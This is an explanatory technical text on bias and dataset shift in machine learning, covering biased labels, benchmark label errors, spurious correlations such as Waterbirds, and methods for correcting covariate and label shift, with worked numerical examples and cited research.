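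Software from the Israeli company Corsight, which Essex Police used to look for wanted people with live cameras, produced a different pattern. In a laboratory test published in March 2026, it recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men on the watchlist, but the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. In a University of Cambridge field test with paid actors, it recognised only 50.7% of the people on its watchlist and was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. This higher recognition rate can disadvantage Black people, because the police are more likely to catch a wanted Black person than a wanted white one. The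 size and even the direction of a gap depend on the algorithm, its settings and the test conditions, so an audit of one product is weak evidence about another.

### Selective collection

Some samples are unrepresentative because of who gets into them. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an infectious disease for which medical data exist only for people whose illness seemed serious enough for further tests. The effect on a model depends on whether inclusion is related to the answer, even among people with the same inputs x:

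odds of illness in the data = true odds × P(included given sick, x) / P(included given healthy, x)

Suppose 5% of people with certain symptoms have the disease, and the sick ones are ten times as likely as the healthy ones to end up in the data, perhaps because they look worse in a way nobody records. The model would learn a probability of about 34% for these symptoms. If inclusion depended only on recorded inputs, such as age, sick and healthy people with the same inputs would be equally likely to be included, and the probability would stay correct. The model would just have fewer examples of people whom doctors rarely test.

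Uneven checking has a similar effect. Suppose workers at each of two factories make mistakes in 5% of items, but inspectors check 80% of the items at the first factory and 20% at the second. The records show mistake rates of 4% and 1%, and a model trained on them would predict a mistake rate four times as high at the first factory. If managers respond by inspecting that factory more, the gap in the records will grow. Suresh and Guttag describe the same problem with using arrests to measure crime, since police patrol some communities more heavily than others.

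### Labels that measure the wrong quantity

A model can learn the wrong thing even from a sample that includes everybody. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program that scores patients by their predicted health costs. According to slides about the study on SCAN Health Plan's website, the program reaches 70 million patients a year.

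Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, based on evidence such as active chronic conditions. The program predicted costs accurately, but health systems spend less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

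Even an accurate prediction can have this effect. Suppose one group's care costs 30% less at every level of illness because its members get fewer appointments, and a programme admits everyone with predicted costs above $10,000. Members of this group qualify only if their illness would cost more than about $14,300 to treat with full access to care, so they must be sicker than other patients to get the same help.

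Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal this problem, because the test labels are wrong in the same way. Suppose that, in the original screening test, doctors diagnose only 70% of sick patients, whatever their score, and the developers record everyone else as healthy. The probability of a recorded diagnosis is then 0.7 times the probability of illness, and training moves the cut-off from 1 to 1.46. The table compares the two cut-offs.

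| Cut-off | Sick patients found | Error rate on recorded labels | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 26.1% | 15.9% |
| 1.46 | 70.6% | 24.5% | 18.3% |

The recorded labels favour the worse cut-off, however large the test set is.

Purely random mistakes do less damage. If clerks accidentally swapped 10% of the labels in each class, the score at which "sick" became the more common label would still be 1. The developers would need more data to locate that score precisely, and the model's probabilities would be less extreme, but its answers would stay the same. Mistakes that mostly go in one direction, such as the missed diagnoses, move that score.

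### Label errors in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They obtained predictions for each example from a model that had not trained on it, and estimated how often examples of each class were labelled as another. They then flagged the examples where the model's predictions most strongly supported a different label. Five paid reviewers checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked only a sample. An example counted as an error if fewer than three reviewers agreed with its original label.

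On average, reviewers confirmed 51% of the flagged cases. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% across the collections, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits (MNIST) to 10.1% for quick sketches (QuickDraw). ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had 2,916 errors among 50,000 validation images, or 5.8%. These figures are lower bounds, because nobody checked the examples that the method didn't flag. "Error" also covers several kinds of problem. For about half of the ImageNet cases, most reviewers agreed on the replacement label that the method suggested. In the rest, the image fit both the original and suggested labels, fit neither, or the reviewers disagreed.

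Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of models on the two image benchmarks that Northcutt and colleagues examined in detail. On the mislabelled images, however, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the correct labels less often, apparently because they had learned some of the labellers' systematic mistakes. If the prevalence of mislabelled examples in ImageNet had risen by 6%, ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A company whose data has more label errors than these benchmarks could therefore pick the wrong model, even though the published rankings may be correct.

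### Features that predict the answer only by coincidence

Even when the labels are accurate, a model can learn to rely on features that go with the right answer only in its training sample, because it uses whatever lowers the average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a test of this called Waterbirds. The model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The background matched the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 showed a waterbird on land.

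A rule based only on the background would be right for 95% of these images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, which reached 97.3% accuracy on average on new images but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The network had classified every training image correctly. A large network can do this by using the background for most images and memorising the exceptions, which doesn't help with new exceptions.

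Similar gaps appeared in two existing datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and fewer than 1% of the training images showed blond men. Accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% in the worst-performing group. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide how two sentences relate. Words such as "never" often appeared in contradictions because of how paid workers had written the sentences. Accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst-performing group.

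### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues changed what training minimises. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, minimises

the largest of the groups' average losses

To do this, the software keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes a training example and computes the loss.
2. It raises the weight of that example's group, by more if the loss is high, and rescales all the weights.
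3. It adjusts the network in proportion to the group's new weight.

A group that the network does badly on therefore gains influence until its loss falls. Fixed weights based on group size don't change with the loss, so they can overemphasise a small group that is easy to learn.

Group DRO initially did little for networks that could memorise their training data because, like cost weights, it loses its influence once every training loss is near zero. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then made memorisation harder by stopping training early or greatly increasing the penalty on large parameter values, to 10,000 times its usual strength for Waterbirds. With this penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group. Ordinary training dropped to 21.3%, because a network that can no longer fit every example fails on the rare cases first.

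Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is an adjustable constant. This term is about eight times larger for the group of 56 waterbirds on land than for the largest group. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

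Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that much of this effort may be unnecessary. When they tested networks trained on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the normal images to 93.7% on birds against a plain grey background. Even for a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The networks had learned what the birds looked like, but their last layer gave the background too much weight.

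Their remedy resembles the two-stage training that developers use for rare classes. After ordinary training, they fit a new last layer to a small dataset with the same number of examples from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy for both approaches.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Sampling all groups equally | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
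| Group DRO, tuned | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Ordinary training, Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

The two baselines for Waterbirds differ by 11 points, so the 1.5-point difference between the best methods is weak evidence that one is better. Both methods lowered average accuracy. On Waterbirds, it fell from 97.0% to 93.5% with group DRO and from 98.1% to 94.2% with last-layer retraining.

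More importantly, group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the small balanced set. With either method, someone must already suspect that the background, or the sex of the person in the photograph, could mislead the model before labelling starts. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all rival methods also use group labels, at least to choose settings. They also describe a later method that doesn't need the balanced set and instead gives more weight to held-back examples with a high loss.

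Retraining the last layer also has a limit, because it can only use features the network has already learned. In a deliberately hard test, each training image combined a simple handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, and the digit always indicated which vehicle was shown. Kirichenko and colleagues could not get accurate predictions about the vehicle by retraining the last layer of a network trained on these images.

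### When does collecting more data help?

Suresh and Guttag compare two hypothetical projects. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her colleague trains a model to predict which job applicants will be suitable, using ratings that people gave to earlier applicants. The model rates women lower, and it continues to do so after he adds data on many more women.

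More data helped with heart attacks because the labels were right and there were too few examples. In the hiring project, the raters had judged women more harshly, and new examples were rated the same way. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model learns the probability of the recorded label given x. If that label is a biased rating, or the cost of care instead of the need for it, a larger sample only makes the model predict the wrong quantity more accurately. The developers have to choose another label, such as a direct measure of health, or change how people assign the existing one.

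Even with correct labels, more data may not be enough if the same rule has to be used for different groups. Suppose the developers of the screening test recruited more people from the small group, whose scores are one point lower, until both groups were the same size. The shared cut-off would then move to 0.5. The small group's error rate would fall from 25.5% to 18.8%, but the large group's would rise from 15.9% to 18.8%. To reach 15.9% in both groups, the model would also need an input that distinguishes them, so that it could apply a different cut-off to each.

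For coincidental features, the kind of data matters more than the amount. Another 5,000 bird photographs from the same source would still pair birds with the matching background 95% of the time. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ordinary network on a version of Waterbirds in which each bird appeared equally often on land and water, worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 73.8% on the usual version. Balancing the data worked about as well as the special training methods, but it required the developers to know which coincidence to remove.

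## What kinds of dataset shift are there, and which can be corrected?

Even a large, representative and correctly labelled training set describes only the conditions under which its developers collected it. If the model is used under different conditions, the distribution of its data also differs, which is called dataset shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that correcting for this shift from unlabelled cases requires an assumption about how the distribution changed. The usual assumption is that one part of the distribution stayed the same, and the right correction depends on which part.

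### Three kinds of shift

There are two ways to split the joint probability of an input and its answer:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x given y)

For the screening test, the first line means drawing a patient's score and then asking how likely a patient with that score is to be sick. The second means drawing whether the patient is sick and then drawing a score from the "sick" or "healthy" curve. Both lines hold for every distribution, but a real change may alter one factor and leave the other unchanged.

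| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | After a smoking ban people smoke less, but the cancer risk of someone with given habits is the same |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | In an epidemic more people have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | Possibly P(x) | After years of inflation, the same income no longer covers the same loan |

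The smoking case comes from Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), and the pneumonia case from Lipton and colleagues.

Label shift normally changes P(y given x) too. For example, a patient with a cough may be much more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic than in August. Below, "concept shift" therefore means a change in P(y given x) that new class frequencies don't explain.

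The direction of cause and effect often suggests whether to assume covariate shift or label shift. A model that predicts cancer from smoking habits predicts an effect from its cause. If people's habits change, the risk of cancer for a given habit stays the same, so covariate shift is a reasonable assumption. Pneumonia causes the shadows on an X-ray, so a model that detects pneumonia from X-rays predicts a cause from its effects, and label shift is the more natural assumption.

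The same definitions apply to samples that were unrepresentative from the start. If a person's chance of entering the training data depends only on the inputs x, the mismatch is covariate shift. If it depends only on the answer y, as when developers deliberately collect equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the mismatch is label shift. If it depends on both, the mismatch is generally neither.

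### Correcting covariate shift with importance weights

Developers want a small average loss in deployment, but they only have labels from training. Under covariate shift, P(y given x) is the same in both, so the deployment average is

sum over all x and y of P_deploy(x) × P(y given x) × L(f(x), y)

Multiplying and dividing by P_train(x) doesn't change its value:

sum over all x and y of P_train(x) × P(y given x) × [P_deploy(x) / P_train(x)] × L(f(x), y)

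This is now an average over the training distribution, with each loss multiplied by the ratio in square brackets, called the importance weight, w(x). An input that is three times as common in deployment as in training counts three times. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that with enough data this ratio is the best weight for a model that can't express the true relationship.

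Developers can estimate the ratio without labels from deployment. One way is to train a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, using equal numbers of each. If it gives an input an 80% probability of coming from deployment, the odds are 4 to 1 and the weight is 4.

Importance weights can reduce deployment error even when the model cannot fit the true relationship. Suppose the model predicts a number instead of a class, the true relationship is y = x², and the developers can only fit a straight line, using squared error as the loss. Training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and in deployment the mean moves to 2. Without weights, the best line is y = 1, with an average squared error of 2 on held-out training data and 34 in deployment. With importance weights, the best line is y = 4x − 3, and the deployment error falls to 2.

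### What the weights cost

Weighting makes the model depend on fewer examples. If some examples count much more than others, the weighted average varies from sample to sample about as much as a plain average over a smaller number of examples, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The average weight is 1, so for a large sample the effective sample size is n divided by the average squared weight. If an input is normal with unit variance and its mean moves from 0 in training to 2 in testing, the weight is w(x) = e^(2x − 2). The average of its square over the training distribution is e⁴, or 54.6, so 10,000 training examples have an effective sample size of about 183. Half of the total weight falls on the roughly 228 examples with x above 2.

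If the mean moves by d, the effective sample size is multiplied by e^(−d²). For 10,000 examples, a move of 1 leaves an effective sample of 3,679, and a move of 3 leaves about one. With several independent inputs the factors multiply, so 20 inputs that each move by only 0.5 leave 67. Images and medical records have far more inputs than that, which is one reason plain importance weighting is hard to use on them.

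Developers can accept a partial correction in return for less noise, for instance by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the straight-line example, this gives:

| Weights | Best line | Squared error in deployment | 10,000 examples count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | y = 1 | 34 | 10,000 |
| Square root of w(x) | y = 2x | 7 | 3,679 |
| w(x) | y = 4x − 3 | 2 | 183 |

The table shows the errors of the best line, which developers would find only with unlimited data. In a small sample, noise would increase these errors, most of all in the last row. For moderate samples, Shimodaira therefore recommends choosing the weights with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

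### When a model needs no weights

If the developers in this example could fit a curve, they would find y = x² from the original data. That curve would also be correct around x = 2, so weighting the data would only add noise.

The same is true of any well-specified model, meaning one whose form can express the true relationship. Tian (2024) argues in lecture slides that the average log loss at any single x is smallest when the model outputs the true probabilities. A model that does this at every x has the smallest average loss whatever the mix of inputs, so changing the mix doesn't change which model is best. In Storkey's smoking example, other people's smoking habits have no bearing on one person's risk if that person's own habits stay the same. Storkey thinks weighting mainly saves computation, by letting developers use a simple model that fits only the region where they need it when a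 richer model would fit everywhere.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) contains a proof that, for a large set of well-specified problems, no algorithm improves on unweighted training in the worst case by more than constant or logarithmic factors. The extra loss in deployment shrinks in proportion to

Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n

Here I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely cases from the training and deployment distributions determine the model's parameters. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose the true relationship is a straight line with constant noise, and the mean input again moves from 0 to 2. The trace is then 6, compared with 2 if the examples came from deployment, so the shift triples the number of examples the developers need. With full importance weights, they would need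 about 55 times that tripled number.

Flexible methods may also work without weights. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reviews work reporting that an unweighted nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case using the most similar training examples, can learn as fast as any method under covariate shift if the true function is smooth enough. Byrd and Lipton found that in large neural networks, the effect of weights often fades during training.

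It is hard to tell whether a model is well specified in the region that matters. A developer can check a curve's shape near x = 0 against thousands of examples, but only about 13 of 10,000 training inputs lie above 3, where almost a sixth of the deployment inputs lie. A model can fit the training data well and still have the wrong form where those data are sparse.

### Where the supports do not overlap

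Importance weighting cannot correct for inputs outside the support of the training distribution. If a hospital trains a model on adults and then uses it on children, P_train(x) is zero for every child, so the weight P_test(x)/P_train(x) has no finite value and there are no training examples of children to reweight.

The weighted average loss can still be low, because it includes only inputs that occur in training. If the model was trained only on adults and 30% of the new patients are children, the loss estimates the model's error only on the other 70%. Predictions for the children depend on the model's functional form holding outside the training data, and reweighting the adults cannot test whether it does.

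### Correcting label shift

Under label shift, the screening model trained on equal numbers of healthy and sick patients keeps its sensitivity and specificity of 84.1% at any prevalence, because both depend only on P(x given y). Its precision (positive predictive value, in medicine) also depends on the prevalence, so it drops to 5.1% when only 1% of patients are sick.

The model's probabilities are wrong for the same reason, but they are easy to correct. By Bayes' rule,

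odds of illness given x = [P(x given sick) / P(x given healthy)] × [P(sick) / P(healthy)]

Label shift doesn't change the first bracket, so the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the new value of the second bracket and divided by its old value. A score of 2 gives old odds of e², or 7.39, which is a probability of 88.1%. The second bracket was 1 in training and is 1/99 in use, so the new odds are 7.39/99, or 0.075, which is a probability of 6.9%.

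*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the rule for any number of classes. Without retraining the model, the user multiplies its probability for each class by the new frequency of that class, divides by the training frequency, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

### Estimating the new class frequencies

Often nobody knows the new frequencies. The share of patients that a model flags is a poor guide to them. At 1% prevalence, the screening test flags 16.5% of patients, most of them wrongly. However, the developers know how often it makes each kind of mistake, so they can work backwards:

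flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a flagged share of 16.55%, the result is (16.55 − 15.87) / 68.27, which is 1%.

Lipton and colleagues analyse the version for many classes. It uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often cases of each true class receive each prediction. The developers measure this table on labelled training data, measure how often the model gives each answer in deployment, and solve the resulting set of equations for the class frequencies. The model may be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the method makes three other demands:

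- P(x given y) must not have changed;
- every class that occurs in deployment must occur in the training data;
- the confusion matrix must be invertible, which fails if the model cannot tell two classes apart at all.

Lipton and colleagues imagine a model that flags pneumonia in the chest X-rays of 0.1% of patients for several months, the same share as in its training data. In January it suddenly flags 5%. They suspect that the true rate is even higher, because the model learned to treat pneumonia as rare. If the model's sensitivity were 60%, it would have correctly flagged 0.06% of patients and wrongly flagged 0.04% in the earlier months, and the formula would give a January rate of about 8.3%.

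These estimates can be noisy. With 10,000 unlabelled patients and a true prevalence of 1%, the standard error for the screening test is about 0.54 percentage points, so the developers could barely distinguish 1% from 2%, or from zero. A less accurate model gives noisier estimates because the formula's denominator is smaller.

Saerens and colleagues proposed another method, which uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. It is a form of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

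1. Start with the class frequencies in the training data.
2. Correct the probabilities of every new case for the current frequencies.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get new frequencies.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the frequencies stop changing.

For the screening test at 1% prevalence, the estimate starts at 50% and drops to 23% after the first round. With enough patients, further rounds bring it close to 1%.

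Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with 20 inputs. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases from each of two classes, applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with different class frequencies, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| True share of the first class | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected with EM | Accuracy, corrected with the true share |
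|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The correction recovered most of the possible gain even when the estimated share was several percentage points off, and it did almost no harm when no shift had occurred. The confusion-matrix estimates erred further towards 50%, perhaps because Saerens and colleagues measured the matrix on the training data, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes than on new cases.

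This one experiment doesn't settle which method is better. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains that the EM method treats the model's outputs as if they were the true probabilities for the training distribution. Unlike the confusion matrix method, it therefore depends on good calibration.

### Why unlabelled data can't reveal concept shift

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner that adds 1 to every score. Healthy patients now average 1 and sick patients 3. At the old cut-off of 1, specificity falls from 84.1% to 50% and sensitivity rises to 97.7%. If half of the patients are sick, the error rate rises from 15.9% to 26.1%.

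Both P(x) and P(y given x) have changed. A patient whose score is now 2 would have scored 1 on the old scanner, so the probability of illness is 50%, not 88%. A developer who sees only the scores would notice only the change in P(x) and might call it covariate shift. Importance weights would not help, because they assume that the old probabilities still hold, so they would leave the cut-off at 1 when it should be 2.

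The same scores could come from a real covariate shift. Perhaps the scanner is unchanged, but doctors have started to refer more people with high scores, in exactly the numbers that reproduce the new distribution of x. The two explanations require different cut-offs:

| | New scanner | New referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are sick | 50% | about 72% |
| Probability of illness at a score of 1.5 | 27% | 73% |
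| Best cut-off | 2 | 1 |
| Error rate at a cut-off of 1 | 26% | about 14% |

P(x) is identical in both columns, so no number of unlabelled scores can show which explanation is right, but a few labels can. Among 20 patients with scores near 1.5, doctors should find about 5 who are sick if the scanner has changed, and about 15 if the referrals have changed.

Unlabelled data can still rule out some explanations. If only the prevalence had changed, at most 2.3% of patients would score above 4, even if all of them were sick. With the new scanner, 8% do, so the developers could reject pure label shift. Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can do more harm than not correcting at all. If the developers didn't check and applied the confusion-matrix method anyway, they would estimate a prevalence of 85%. The odds correction would then lower the cut-off to 0.13, and specificity would drop from 50%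 to 19%.

In the hardest case, P(x) doesn't change. If a medical association adopts a stricter definition of a disease, the patients and their scores stay the same, and only the correct diagnoses change.

Storkey puts changes in measurement, like the new scanner, in a separate category he calls domain shift. Some underlying quantity keeps its relationship to the answer, and only the way of measuring it changes. Developers can undo such a shift if they can work out how old readings correspond to new ones. Storkey's example is a correction that adjusts the brightness of photographs from two cameras until their pixel values have similar distributions. For the scanner, subtracting 1 from every score corrects the shift. But a developer who chose that number by matching distributions would have to assume that the patient population had not changed. Running the same samples through both scanners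 would avoid this assumption.

A change in P(y given x) can also come from a change in an unrecorded input. In the previous section's example, a small group of patients had scores that were all one point lower. At a score of 0.5, the probability of illness is 27% in the large group and 73% in the small one. If the small group's share of patients rises from 5% to 50%, the overall probability at that score rises from 29% to 50%, although nothing has changed within either group. If the developers record each patient's group, the same change is ordinary covariate shift. Storkey thinks shifts in the mix of sources behind the data may be the most common kind.

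### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in deployment that doesn't assume any particular kind of shift. For every model h in a set of possible models H,

error in deployment ≤ error in training distribution + ½ d + λ

The first term on the right is the ordinary error rate that developers estimate with a held-out test set.

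The second term, ½ d, measures how far the inputs have moved, but only in ways that matter to models in H. Any two models in H disagree on some share of the training inputs and some share of the deployment inputs, and ½ d is the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled cases, which adds a margin for sampling error. This margin shrinks as the number of cases grows and is larger for more complex sets of models.

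The third term, λ, is the smallest sum of the two error rates that any single model in H can achieve. If λ is large, no model in H does well on both the old and the new data, so training on the old data can't be expected to find a good model for the new.

The proof compares h with that best joint model, h\*:

1. The deployment error of h is at most the deployment error of h\* plus the share of deployment cases on which h and h\* disagree.
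2. That share is at most ½ d larger than the share of training cases on which they disagree.
3. The disagreement on training cases is at most the training error of h plus the training error of h\*.

Adding these up gives the limit, with the two errors of h\* forming λ.

For the new scanner, the first term is 15.9%. Two models with different cut-offs disagree on scores that fall between those cut-offs, and the share of such scores differs between the scanners by at most 24.2 percentage points. The best joint cut-off is 1.5, with an error rate of 18.8% on each scanner, so λ, the sum of the two rates, is 37.5% after rounding. The three terms add up to a limit of 77.6%. The actual error rate of 26.1% is within this limit, as the theorem guarantees, but the limit is higher than the 50% error rate expected from a coin toss.

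It is mainly useful for showing what has to be true for a model to transfer. Developers can make ½ d small by transforming the inputs until old and new cases look alike, but they can't measure λ without labels from deployment. In the scanner example, subtracting 1 from every new score makes the two distributions identical, so d is zero. If the scanner changed, this correction returns the error rate to 15.9%. If the referrals changed instead, it raises the error rate from about 14% to about 25%.

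### What the impossibility results rule out

The next question is whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid depending on d and λ. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered algorithms that receive labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment cases, and studied three assumptions:

- the inputs have similar distributions, so d is small;
- some model in H does well in both places, so λ is small;
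- P(y given x) is the same in both places, which is covariate shift.

The first two together are enough for learning to succeed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that covariate shift with only one of them is not enough for any algorithm to succeed.

One of their examples puts the training inputs at the odd positions on a finely spaced line and the deployment inputs at the even positions. All training cases have the answer 0, and all deployment cases 1. The two sets of inputs are almost indistinguishable to a model that uses a cut-off. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both sets and so none has two answers. Yet a model that learns from the training cases is wrong on nearly every deployment case.

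The proof uses two worlds in which the algorithm receives the same data. In one, the answer at every even position is 1, and in the other it is 0. The algorithm makes the same predictions in both, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, and it is wrong at least half of the time in one of them.

A second pair of examples shows how this affects importance weighting. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 for all others. Each possible model answers 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Ordinary training picks a cut-off of 0.7, which gives the wrong answer on 10% of the training cases. All deployment inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. If the correct answers there are still 1, the ordinary model is always wrong, while weighting moves the cut-off to 1 and removes every error. If the correct answers there have changed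 to 0, the ordinary model is always right and the weighted one is always wrong. The available data are the same in both cases.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee for all problems that meet the stated assumptions, but a method can still work on a particular problem. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that adaptation works in practice. In real problems, the correct answer seldom alternates between neighbouring inputs. The theorems also don't contradict the methods for label shift, which instead assume that P(x given y) stays the same.

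Non-overlapping inputs make the proofs simple, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that their examples also work if the inputs missing from training instead have a very small probability there. Importance weighting would then be valid in principle, but the weights would be huge and the effective sample size would be close to zero.

All these impossibility results assume that the developers have no labels from deployment. With even a few, they can train on a mixture of old and new cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse models that minimise

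α × error on new cases + (1 − α) × error on old cases

With α = 1, the model uses only the new cases, which are relevant but few. A smaller α adds many old cases, which reduces noise but can bias the model by up to (1 − α) × (½ d + λ). The best α depends on how much the distributions differ and how many old and new cases there are. In the paper's experiments on classifying the sentiment of texts, intermediate values of α did better than using only old cases, only new cases, or giving every case the same weight.

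## How much accuracy is lost under real shifts, and can training prevent it?

The impossibility results describe the worst case. To find out how badly models do on shifts that actually occur, researchers test a model on cases from another hospital, camera, country or year and compare the result with its ordinary test score. A lower score may reflect harder cases or a different definition of the labels rather than harm from the shift.

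### Repeating the ImageNet test

A model can score lower on a new test set even when that set was made in the same way as the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built such sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in a similar period. Paid online workers checked the labels using the original instructions. The new set contained 10,000 images, and the tested models spanned about a decade of research.

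Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best ImageNet model and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, an early neural network. On CIFAR-10, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point.

Another possible explanation was that researchers had compared models on the same test images for almost ten years and had gradually chosen settings that suited those images. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most. In fact, the ranking of the models barely changed, and the better models lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the results lay close to a straight line:

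new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models recovered their original accuracy almost exactly. A small difference in how people select photographs can therefore change a model's accuracy by more than ten points.

### Shifts in ten real tasks

If the new cases are harder, even a model trained on similar cases would do worse on them. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs. The model might do badly in a new region because the plants look different there, or because they grow so densely that any model would do badly. To isolate the effect of the shift, researchers need to train a second model partly on images from the new region and test both models on the same new images.

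WILDS is a collection of ten datasets, each divided into domains (sources such as hospitals or cameras). Where Koh and colleagues had enough data from the new domains, they made the comparison on those domains. Otherwise, they compared the new domains with held-out cases from the old ones. The table gives six of the results for ordinary training. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for the animal dataset, which uses F1 averaged over species.

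| Task | New domains | Reference score | Reference cases | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Another hospital | 93.2 | Old hospitals | 70.3 |
| Animals in photographs | Other cameras | 47.0 | Old cameras | 31.0 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Other laboratory batches | 39.8 | New batches | 29.9 |
| Heads of wheat | Other fields | 63.3 | New fields | 49.6 |
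| Land use in satellite images, worst region | Later years | 48.6 | Later years | 32.3 |
| Completing computer code | Other software projects | 75.4 | Old projects | 67.9 |

The results for cells, wheat and land use are the strongest evidence that a shift lowered accuracy, because both models were tested on the same kind of new cases. The tumour result is less certain, because its score after the shift had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs, and the new hospital's slides might simply be harder to classify.

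These gaps are also larger than a typical shift would produce, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They list several realistic shifts that reduced accuracy only slightly, including new locations in object recognition for self-driving cars. In data on police stops in New York, a model did much worse for some races and locations, but training it specifically on those groups didn't reduce the gap. Koh and colleagues suggest that noisier records for these groups caused the gap, rather than a shift.

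The models trained on a mixture of domains also help distinguish kinds of shift. If one model does well on both the old and new domains, the term λ in Ben-David and colleagues' limit is small. This means a good joint rule exists, and the model trained only on old data failed to find it. Koh and colleagues found no such rule when they tried to predict where certain proteins bind to DNA in different cell types. The same DNA sequence can require different answers in different cells, which is concept shift unless the model also gets enough information about the cell.

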